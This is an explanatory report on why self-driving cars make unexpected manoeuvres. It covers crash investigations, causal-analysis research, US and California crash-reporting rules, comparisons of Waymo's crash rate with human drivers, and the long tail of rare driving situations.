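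A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures can help separate the effects of Uber's design choices. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber had capped braking at about 0.7 *g* and limited how quickly it could build up to 5 metres per second squared per second. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap, but it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the build-up rate to 20.

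| Change | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| Brakes at once, within the old limits | 35 mph |
| Brakes at once, with the faster build-up | 23 mph |
| Brakes moderately (0.3 *g*) from four seconds before impact | Stops about 10 metres short |

Removing the one-second delay alone would have cut the impact speed by only about 4 mph. A correct forecast would have mattered far more, because the car could then have stopped without an emergency.

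*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) describes an attempt to question a car's decision-making more systematically after a crash, using a program that checks logical conditions automatically. In one simulated example, a truck hides a pedestrian from the car, and a traffic-management system at the junction wrongly warns the car about a cyclist. An investigator can ask whether the car would have acted differently if the warning had been correct.

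### Searching a crash for its causes

The simplest test of a cause is to remove it and see whether the event still happens. This works for Cruise's map error, but it fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. If two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down, the forest still burns without one of them, so by this test neither arsonist caused the fire.

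Philosophers and computer scientists developed a theory called actual causality to explain why one particular event happened, whereas crash statistics measure how often a type of event happens. Researchers at King's College London and Rice University applied the theory to a self-driving car in a simulator (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, 2026).

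Their simulator, LiteRacer, puts a car on a track scattered with round obstacles. A neural network steers the car using lidar images. The researchers collected 32 crashes on tracks with six to 15 obstacles. To find the smallest set of obstacles that could reproduce each crash, their algorithm removed some of them, ran the simulation again and checked whether the car still hit the same obstacle. The algorithm left out of its explanations any obstacles that the car had not yet detected.

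On the tracks with 15 obstacles, a typical explanation included only three of them. But each additional obstacle doubles the number of combinations to try, and an exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 simulation runs.

To save time, the researchers first tested a random sample of removals and used the results to score each obstacle's responsibility for the crash. The score is 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest group that includes the obstacle and whose removal changes the outcome. An obstacle whose removal alone changes the outcome scores 1, and one that matters only as part of a pair scores a half. The algorithm then tried the highest-scoring obstacles first.

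With 200 sample runs, scoring cut the total to 399 and still found the smallest explanation every time. A rougher version with a smaller sample took about 109 runs in total, but typically listed nine or ten obstacles instead of three. On the hardest tracks, scoring cut the number of runs about threefold for exact explanations and tenfold for rough ones. On the tracks with six obstacles, it took more runs than trying every combination. The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* repeats the team's claim that the method cuts the computing needed by "orders of magnitude", which is more than these results show.

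Knowing how to reproduce a crash doesn't always tell engineers how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. If engineers remove only obstacle 3, the crash still happens because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it.

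In the Cruise crash, the side-impact error and the map error were together enough to make the car drive on, given the other circumstances that evening. Correcting either error would have prevented this. In Tempe, by contrast, fixing the delay in braking would have left the false forecasts in place.

Yaacov and colleagues tested their search for preventive changes on 1,500 crashes in two simulators. The search took fewer runs than an exhaustive search in every setting, though in one the number fell only from 340 to 324. The team then used the results to look for small changes to a scene that would let the car pass safely. In almost every setting, these changes were smaller than those found by a rival method or by random search. In the simpler simulator, random search also found a safe version every time, so the team's method had an advantage there only in the size of its changes.

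These methods don't yet match what investigators did in Tempe. The simulated obstacles stand still, while real road users move and react. The algorithm also identifies only which parts of a scene mattered, so engineers would still have to find the fault in the software. It might show that the crash depended on Herzberg's bicycle, for example, but not that the software was discarding her earlier positions.

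### When one network does everything

The NTSB could trace the Tempe crash to a wrong forecast of Herzberg's path because Uber's software recorded its labels, forecasts and plans separately. An end-to-end network may not produce such records. If a car driven by one had hit Herzberg, investigators might never have learned whether the network had failed to detect her or had misjudged where she was going.

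Repairs to a learned network are also harder to test. Uber's engineers could change the tracking rule and leave the rest of the software alone. But retraining a network to handle jaywalkers can alter how it responds to cyclists or parked cars, so comparing the old and new versions doesn't isolate a single change.

A car that uses neural networks can still leave useful records. Cruise used a trained network to forecast other road users' movements, according to the annex to its filing, but investigators could still compare the forecasts with what the sensors had detected and what the planner then did. Investigators lose this evidence mainly when a system merges detection, forecasting and planning.

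Developers of end-to-end systems argue that dividing the task into separate stages causes failures, and the Tempe crash supports that argument. Uber's sensors had the information needed to forecast Herzberg's path, but a hand-written rule discarded it between one stage and the next. A network trained on the whole task might have learned to use her movement without assigning her a fixed label, but it might also have learned an equally damaging shortcut that would be harder to find.

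They also point out that engineers can experiment on a network without understanding its internal numbers. Engineers can remove or move a pedestrian in a simulated scene and rerun the network thousands of times. The King's College method works this way and needs no access to the system's internals. But it needs a simulator realistic enough to reproduce the original failure, which is much easier to build for a toy track than for a city street at night.

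Engineers can also train the network to produce a readable explanation as it drives. In 2023 the British company Wayve demonstrated LINGO-1, a model that comments on driving in plain English. Such explanations could give investigators a place to start, but a network can produce a plausible reason that had no influence on what the car did. Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the scene. If the stated reason for braking is a pedestrian at the kerb, the car should no longer brake when they remove the pedestrian.

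## What the reports leave out, and how the record compares with human drivers

The investigators in Tempe and San Francisco had full logs, but outsiders usually learn of an unexpected manoeuvre from a complaint, a company's report, a police record or a video, all of which miss a great deal. Owners' complaints rise and fall with publicity, and an empty robotaxi has no passenger to report what happened. The crash reports that companies must file leave out most of the events described so far, because the car didn't hit anything.

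### When a company must file a report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025, requires more than 100 named companies to report certain crashes on public roads if driver assistance or an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30 seconds cover cases in which the driver switched the system off at the last moment, as Musk said happened with the Cybertruck in Houston.

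Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs a tow. Companies must report milder crashes only if an automated driving system was on. Those reports are due by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if there was less damage but the company's car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. Fines for breaking the rules can reach $27,874 a day.

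The table applies these rules to some invented events.

| Event | Report to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| A car on driver assistance slows by 15 mph for a shadow, and nothing hits it | None |
| A car on driver assistance scrapes along a barrier, with no injury and no airbag | None |
| A driverless car passes between cones into a closed lane and touches nothing | None |
| A driverless car brakes for nothing and the car behind bumps it, causing $600 of damage | None |
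| The same bump causes $3,000 of damage | By the 15th of the next month |
| A driverless car breaks a chain across a road, causing $200 of damage | By the 15th of the next month |
| Either kind of car knocks a cyclist down | Within five days |

A driverless car that gets stuck in floodwater also appears to fall outside the order, even if it needs a tow, because the order defines a crash as an impact with another road user or property.

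The $1,000 threshold dates from the 2025 amendment. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it filters out many minor incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary car. That saves work, but it also removes small rear-end collisions, which could be an early sign that a driverless car is stopping for no reason.

NHTSA also turned down requests to collect data on near misses, because of the burden on companies. That objection is fair for near misses that someone would first have to define and search for, but weaker for entries into closed lanes, which Waymo had already found and counted. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation, so the dispute will probably return.

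Recall filings supply some of the missing information. The public did not know how many closed freeway lanes Waymo's cars had entered until the company filed its recalls. But a filing appears only after the company or NHTSA decides that a problem is a safety defect. If a company treats a strange manoeuvre as a one-off, the evidence can stay in its own logs.

### Crashes the carmaker doesn't hear about

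A company's duty to report starts when it learns of a crash, from any source. Robotaxi operators usually know at once. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, makers of privately owned cars may never find out unless the owner tells them. A carmaker whose vehicles send back detailed data may therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars crash just as often but send back less.

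Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate its driver assistance, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026), but the NTSB found that this data did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new cars with driver assistance to notify the maker of any reportable crash.

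Tesla collects far more data, but its reports have gaps too. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The problem came up again in the investigation of FSD crashes in glare, dust and fog. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened while the system was on. The agency believes this could have led Tesla to under-report crashes for parts of the period. The nine crashes in the investigation are therefore a minimum, and a rise or fall in Tesla's reported crashes could reflect a change in its record-keeping.

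### What a report can omit

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA sees the full text, but the public version leaves out details that an outsider would need to understand an odd manoeuvre.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, read accounts of hundreds of crashes involving driverless and test cars. Nearly all contained redactions, and some were blank. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that it saw no clear reason to hide road names, which other crash databases include. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road rarely are.

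Redaction can leave the public with little more than a count of crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three fatal crashes from federal records in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on. As the Texas house crash showed, knowing that the software was on doesn't establish what it did.

Reports can also be wrong. NHTSA has opened an audit of Avride because the company reported no injuries in some crashes where local police had recorded injured occupants. In other cases Avride first reported an injury and later changed the report to none. Such a change may correct an honest mistake, since companies must file before they have checked the facts. But the audit casts doubt on the injury count in NHTSA's main Avride investigation, which began with 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury.

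Even the number of Avride's crashes is unclear. The company's recall filing, published by NHTSA, mentions 21 incidents rather than 16. The list of reports behind the case includes three versions of one report, so the larger figure may count some crashes more than once.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about its 2023 San Francisco crash described the collision but left out that the robotaxi then dragged the woman. California's DMV acted against the company after claims that it had also paused a video of the crash before the dragging began, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The law firm that Cruise hired concluded instead that staff had meant to show the whole video but had connection problems, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5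 million over the incomplete reports.

On either account, regulators depended on Cruise to tell them what the car had recorded. Police and witnesses could describe the scene, but only Cruise had the car's video and logs.

### California's new rules

California collects more information than the federal government does, and its DMV rewrote the rules in April 2026. Previously, companies with a permit to carry the public in driverless cars did not have to send the DMV crash reports, though they did so anyway. The new rules require every permit holder to report crashes, even if NHTSA drops its order, and also require companies to report their mileage.

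Companies must now also report immobilisations, which the DMV previously learned of from social media and the news. An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. This narrow definition would apparently exclude most of the long stops during San Francisco's power cut, because the cars later drove on by themselves. Yet emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times that day and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

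The rule on hard braking comes closest to covering phantom braking. It applies when a car slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. The company must state what the software detected that made the car brake. But the rule applies only to testing permits, so it doesn't cover Waymo's passenger service. Its threshold of about 0.5 *g* is also higher than the typical sudden slowdown in the Tesla complaints, which was around 0.34 *g*.

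The DMV also dropped its best-known data, the disengagement reports, which recorded each time a test car's software switched off or the test driver took over for safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports mixed serious problems with routine precautions and gave little insight into safety. The criticism is sound because a cautious company whose test drivers took over readily could look worse than a reckless one.

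However, the replacement may miss odd manoeuvres. Companies must report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the software from driving reliably. If every component works but the software turns the car into an oncoming lane, a company could argue that nothing failed. The DMV would then learn of the manoeuvre only if the car crashed or someone else reported it.

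The police are one such source. In 2026, officers in California gained the power to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. But the officer leaves the notice with the car's documents, and the company has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV. Police don't have to send a copy, and the rules set no specific penalty. An officer also has to witness the violation.

Online videos can reveal manoeuvres that nobody has to report, and clips of Avride cars changing lanes dangerously circulated widely. But mistakes are less likely to be filmed when few people are around. San Francisco officials argued in 2023 that they were hearing about only a fraction of stalled robotaxis because most stalled late at night. People also rarely upload uneventful journeys, so clips can't show how common mistakes are.

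Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars requires operators to store data when a car has a near-accident, swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly, or when remote staff intervene, and the federal vehicle authority can demand that data. This is closer to a record of unexpected manoeuvres than anything in the American rules, although storing the data doesn't make it public. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors who will investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do.

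### A count needs a distance

Even if every strange manoeuvre were made public, the total would be of little use without knowing how much driving it covered.

Waymo recorded 11 entries into closed freeway lanes in the 40 days to November 9, 2026. Fortune reported that month that Waymo's cars were giving half a million rides a week, which comes to nearly three million rides over the 40 days, or about 260,000 for each entry. Most of those rides may not have used a freeway. If 5% did, for ten miles each, the cars made one entry every 130,000 freeway miles. If 20% did, the figure is about 520,000 miles. Waymo hasn't published the number needed to tell which estimate is closer.

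Even freeway miles are only a proxy for how many closures the cars met. The cars got one in ten wrong if they met 110 closures, which would be alarming, but only one in 10,000 wrong if they met 110,000, and many human drivers might do worse than that.

NHTSA does not collect mileage under its order, which it describes as an early-warning system that isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can request mileage during an investigation. California's new mileage reports will help researchers calculate overall crash rates, but a statewide total isn't enough to calculate a rate for freeway closures.

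### Waymo's crash rate

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that Waymo is the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate how often other companies' driverless cars crash. Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, whoever was at fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles, against an estimated 3.77).

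Waymo's researchers had to construct the human figure. They started with police records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas. They then corrected for crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of injury crashes:

*corrected rate* = *police-reported rate* ÷ (1 − 0.32)

This adjustment raises the human rate by 47%. The comparison also gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. The method follows Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who applied it to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles.

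Most of Waymo's advantage remains without the correction for unreported crashes. The human crash rate falls to about 2.56, and the advantage shrinks from 82% to 74%.

The choice of area matters more. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS researchers calculated 1.27. The correction explains part of this fivefold difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since IIHS averaged a whole urban area and Waymo focused on the streets its cars use. Waymo's rate in the city, 0.67, is still 47% lower than the IIHS figure for human drivers. That comparison disadvantages Waymo because its cars drive on busier streets, so the advantage looks real, though its size is uncertain.

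### An independent check

The best outside test is the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and had 977 incidents after removing duplicates. They excluded about a quarter, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or nothing that counted as a crash had occurred.

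The researchers then had to make the remaining 736 comparable with human crashes. Reports on driverless cars include scrapes that most people would ignore, so the researchers read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. This judgement is subjective, but counting every "maybe" as a yes made the driverless cars' record look worse, not better.

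Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes of this kind, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same cities. It had 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes.

Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. If crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%. This adjustment gives a better measure of how well the software drives, but it leaves out the injuries avoided because no passenger was in the car.

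The study covers too few miles to compare fatal crash rates reliably. Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been in only about one over the same distance.

Sudden braking would show up in rear-end collisions. Waymo's own data show 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, against an expected 169 for human drivers. That 48% reduction is the smallest clear improvement for any type of injury crash, compared with 96% for crashes at junctions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rarely ran into the car in front. They also found that other drivers hit Waymos from behind about 40% less often than they hit cars driven by people, though the numbers were too small to be sure of this difference.

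A Waymo that stops abruptly could cause some of these collisions, but the data don't separate those crashes from ordinary cases of a distracted driver hitting a car at a red light. NHTSA previously investigated Cruise's cars for inappropriate hard braking after several rear-end collisions, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

Both comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or texting. That is the right standard for judging whether replacing today's traffic with Waymos would reduce injuries. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to meet, but nobody has reliable figures for how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe".

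### Tesla's robotaxis

There is far less evidence about Tesla's robotaxis. The company launched the service in Austin in June 2025 with employees on board to monitor the cars, so the service's early record doesn't show how the software performs alone. Tesla has since put its driverless Cybercab into commercial use there. In response, NHTSA opened an audit of whether the vehicle meets federal safety standards, which is a separate question from how well it drives.

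Tesla publishes crash figures for FSD (Supervised), but they measure the software and a human driver together. If the driver stops the car from running a red light, the software's mistake doesn't show up in the crash figures. Supervised cars can therefore have a good record even if the software would drive badly by itself. Waymo's results don't show how Tesla's software would perform alone either, because Waymo's cars use different sensors and software.

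### People make these mistakes too

Drivers with ordinary common sense often enter floods and roadworks. According to the US National Weather Service, more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. A foot of fast-moving water can carry away a small car, and many people don't know this or misjudge the depth.

Crashes in American roadworks killed about 900 people in 2023. Many were ordinary collisions, such as a lorry hitting the back of a queue, so the figure doesn't show how many drivers mistook a closed lane for an open one. But in a 2024 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 64% of highway contractors reported at least one crash into their work zones in the previous year. State officials also estimate, from bus drivers' one-day counts, that American motorists illegally pass stopped school buses around 40 million times a school year.

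A driverless car's entry into a flood therefore doesn't show that it lacks something every human driver has. But people and software may make the same mistake for different reasons. A person who drives into a flood is often in a hurry, or has crossed the same dip safely before. Someone who drives into roadworks may be drunk or looking at a phone. Hurry and distraction don't explain why Waymo's software drove between the cones, and other copies of it made the same mistake on the same night.

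None of these figures gives a human rate to compare with Waymo's. Calculating one would require knowing how often people come to a flooded road or a coned-off lane and how often they drive in, but nobody counts the drivers who turn round.

### What a good average can hide

Waymo's 82% figure covers only crashes that injured someone. None of its 24 known entries into closed lanes injured anyone, so they don't affect the figure. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where those entries happened.

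A low average can also conceal a high rate in unusual situations. Suppose that floods, roadworks and other odd situations account for a share *s* of human injury crashes. If the software's crash rate is *a* times the human rate in ordinary traffic and *b* times the human rate in odd situations, then

*overall rate compared with people* = (1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × *b*

If *s* is 1%, and the software is ten times safer than people in ordinary traffic (*a* = 0.1) but ten times more dangerous in odd situations (*b* = 10), its overall rate is about 0.2 times the human rate. That is 80% fewer injury crashes, close to what Waymo reports. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars may well be safer than people in floods too, but we can't tell from the average.

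Waymo's cars were involved in an average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles from every cause, including other drivers' mistakes. Strange manoeuvres can account for only part of that, so on the streets covered by the data they have caused far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers' errors have. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an average human driver for a trip across town has good reason to prefer the Waymo.

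Fewer crashes at junctions don't help a road worker standing behind a row of cones, who needs to know how often a car will drive through it. Waymo would have to publish how many road closures its cars encountered, as well as how many they entered, to show this.

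## Why situations that are easy for people can be rare for software

When a driverless car does something odd, its supporters often blame an edge case, meaning a situation too unusual for anyone to have prepared for. But most drivers handle these situations without much thought, and some of them, such as roadworks, come up every week. The explanation can still be right if these situations are rare in the software's training data.

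### Rare, hard and strange

The engineer Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, defines an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it. People in heavy coats are an edge case for software trained only on data from summer. His team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks.

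"Rare", "hard" and "strange" mean different things, though people often treat them as the same. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, a rare and strange sight of the kind he thinks general-purpose vision software handles fairly well. Low sun is common and familiar, but it is hard for cameras. A road worker holding a stop sign on a pole looks normal to drivers, but may be hard for software that has mostly learned from signs fixed in the ground.

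The long tail is the very large number of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. The name comes from a graph that ranks situations from most to least common, with a few tall bars on the left and a long, low stretch to the right. Liu and Feng complained in their 2022 paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, that engineers used the term without a clear definition.

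"Heavy tail" has a stricter meaning. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a tail whose probabilities are not exponentially bounded, which means that they shrink too slowly to ignore. If each kind of situation is half as common as the one ranked above it, all the kinds after the 20th together make up only about one event in a million. If there are instead a million kinds and each one's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the 100th is a hundredth as common as the first, those after the 20th make up about three quarters of all events.

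### Trouble on ordinary streets

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, took his examples from his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the one-way streets are so narrow that nobody can pass a stopped vehicle. A self-driving car's sensors detect a stationary vehicle blocking the lane in every case, but the best response depends on why it has stopped. A delivery van probably won't stop again soon, so it makes sense to wait and follow it. A rubbish lorry will stop every few yards, so a driver should take the first side street. A gentle toot usually gets a texting driver moving, but would be rude to someone helping a frail person out of a car.

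On another day Brooks reached the end of his street, where he had to turn right, and found the way blocked by roadworks and a small "No Entry" sign. His only strictly legal choice was to stay there, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. He pointed out that empty driverless cars might pile up at such a junction until a police officer came to direct them with a series of gestures, which he doubted any neural network of the time could follow. Software has improved since then. The Waymo that crashed in May 2026 had first obeyed an officer's signal to stop.

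Nearly everything in Brooks's examples is familiar, and the difficulty comes from the combinations. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) shows how quickly the number of combinations grows. If a scene has *n* independent features that can each be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ types of scene. For a car at a T-junction, three such features are turning left, facing oncoming traffic and waiting for a pedestrian, which give eight types. A recording of one type covers 12.5% of them. With 20 features, there are more than a million types.

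Only a few combinations change what the car should do. In one of Koopman's examples, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

### Ten kinds of trouble or 100,000

Two fleets can run into trouble equally often, but one fleet's problems can be much easier to fix. In this invented example, every kind of trouble within a fleet is equally common.

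| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of trouble | 10 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 10,000 miles | Once in 100 million miles |
| How often any trouble occurs | Once in 1,000 miles | Once in 1,000 miles |
| Kinds that engineers fix | 5 | 1,000 |
| Fall in the rate of trouble | 50% | 1% |
| Driving needed to meet half the kinds | About 6,500 miles | About 69 million miles |

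Fleet B's engineers do 200 times as many repairs, with almost no improvement to show for them. Koopman (2018) gave a similar example with larger numbers in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. A car meets one dangerous surprise every million miles, and the company tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the company meets each about ten times and can hope to fix them all. With 100,000 kinds, it meets only about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

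*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, warns that a company may never reach acceptable safety if it only drives until something fails and then fixes it. He presented the heavy tail as a possibility rather than a measured fact. Real fleets probably fall between A and B, improving quickly on the common kinds of situation and then slowly on the rest.

The calculation also assumes that each fix repairs only one kind of trouble. If each of Fleet B's 1,000 fixes also covered 49 related kinds, the rate would fall by half instead of 1%. Waymo's June 2026 update included such a broad fix, which slowed the car in any suspected roadworks. People rely heavily on broad rules. A driver who knows that a row of cones marks a closed lane can apply this to thousands of layouts, so thousands of kinds of trouble for narrowly trained software may be a single kind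 for a person.

### Estimating what nobody has met yet

A company can't list the kinds of trouble it has never met, but it can estimate how likely the next event is to be one of them. The method comes from Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the quantity it estimates the "missing" probability mass. The Good–Turing estimate is

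*chance that the next event is of a new kind* ≈ *N*₁ ÷ *N*

where *N* is the number of events so far and *N*₁ is the number whose kind has occurred exactly once. To see why, pick any event in the log and imagine that it had happened last. It would have been new at that point only if no other event in the log was of the same kind, so the share of such events is a fair guess for the next one.

After 100,000 miles, Fleets A and B would each have logged about 100 events. Fleet A would have logged each of its ten kinds about ten times, so *N*₁ would be close to zero and a new kind would be very unlikely. In Fleet B's log, almost every event would be the only one of its kind, so the next event would almost certainly be a new kind. The company could therefore tell which problem it had long before it had seen most of the kinds.

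The estimate depends on how engineers sort the events. If they count Waymo's 24 known entries into closed lanes as one kind, none of them adds to *N*₁, but if they count each layout separately, many might. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, which stops being true when a company expands to a new city. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to include situations that appear too rarely in the data for the software to handle reliably, as well as those that never appear.

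By the rule of three, a system that has driven *n* miles without an event could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n* per mile, at 95% confidence. This is because, at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of *n* miles without an event is about *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3.

The same rule applies to road closures. If a company's updated cars encounter 300 closures and don't drive into any of them, they could still be getting one closure in 100 wrong. To show that they get fewer than one in 10,000 wrong, they would have to handle about 30,000 closures without a mistake.

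Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, calculated that New York's taxis drove about 134 million miles for each critical crash. A driverless fleet would therefore need to drive about 400 million miles without a critical crash to show that it was at least as safe. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that every software update may invalidate the evidence from miles driven before it.

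The rule also assumes independent trials. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out that cars with identical software don't provide them. If five such cars encounter the same closure on one night, that is closer to one test than to five.

### Common hazards in many versions

Roadworks, school buses and police officers directing traffic are common, so rarity on the road can't explain why cars mishandle them. Tech Brew reported that developers often don't class trouble with school buses as an edge case, because the buses are common. Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after a software release in August 2025, although the buses had not become rarer. Uber's test operators were also familiar with jaywalkers before the Tempe crash.

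Koopman's definition avoids this objection because it depends only on the training data. But he also argues that any mistake by a car without an equipment fault is an edge case by definition. If so, calling a mistake an edge case doesn't explain it, because every such mistake would qualify. To test the explanation, outsiders would need to know what the training data contained before the mistake, and companies rarely publish this.

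nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, contains only 19 drives through roadworks among its 1,000 scenes, according to *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gathered more than 7,000 images of roadworks from 18 American cities. Among 8,242 temporary signs, they found 360 different texts and 62 different graphics, most of them uncommon. Barriers and police cars also looked different from city to city.

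Software trained on general images handled this variety poorly. On a standard 100-point measure of object detection, the better of two ready-made detectors scored 4.2 on roadworks equipment, while a detector trained on the new images scored 30.4. Newer detectors may do better, but the comparison shows that training on millions of other pictures can leave a program poorly prepared for an everyday scene.

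Detection is only part of the problem. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) turned dashcam videos of roadworks into simulated drives and tested planning software that had learned from a million samples of mostly ordinary driving. They gave the software the positions of all the recorded cones, signs and vehicles, so it didn't have to detect them. The three planners that relied only on learning scored between 18 and 33 out of 100. A planner with hand-written rules scored 53, and one that combined learning with rules scored 57.5.

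The researchers then removed all the other traffic. The best planner's score rose only to 62, so most of the difficulty came from the layout of the roadworks. The scoring penalised a planner for leaving the lanes that the human driver had used. When the researchers allowed every mapped lane, the best planner scored 69. The recorded human driving scored over 90, but only because the researchers had kept the scenes where it did.

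These are research planners, and Waymo has far more data on roadworks. Still, the experiment is good evidence that variety within a common type of situation can cause software that drives well elsewhere to fail. It is also consistent with Waymo's record on closed lanes, where the cars kept making the same kind of mistake after an update.

Variety explains the other failures less well. The car that lost sight of a police officer had already obeyed the signal to stop, so missing examples may not have been the main problem. The first school-bus cases came from a conflict between two parts of the software.

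### Can developers shorten the tail?

Developers reply that fewer situations are missing from the training data as they collect more driving, select examples better and simulate situations their cars haven't encountered. There is evidence that all three methods help, but the gains vary widely.

Training on more driving data helps, but with diminishing returns. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) lists several studies in which driving models improved steadily with more data, often following a power law, where each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same fraction. If that fraction is 10%, halving the error takes nearly 100 times as much data.

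Adding more training data sometimes brings almost no further improvement. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports results from versions of the chipmaker Nvidia's driving model trained on different amounts of video. Going from 100,000 clips to 500,000 cut the error in the predicted path by 13.4%, and going to 2 million brought the total reduction to only 14.0%. But Nvidia kept the model small and the amount of training fixed, so a larger model trained for longer might have gained more from the extra clips.

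How much a planner improves with more training data also depends on its design. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), a planner that predicted a single path improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. A diffusion planner, which can generate a range of possible paths, kept improving at the same rate up to the largest amount of data tested. The extra scenes were therefore still useful for training, even though the first planner gained less from them.

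Much of the extra driving is also repetitive. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) notes that uneventful behaviour such as driving straight dominates the training data. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's researchers searched 6.4 million miles of logs for difficult situations. An automatic filter kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers then rejected most of those, leaving about 0.03%, or one mile in 3,000. The researchers sorted what remained into categories that include roadworks, junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. Much of Waymo's long tail therefore consists of unusual versions of everyday things.

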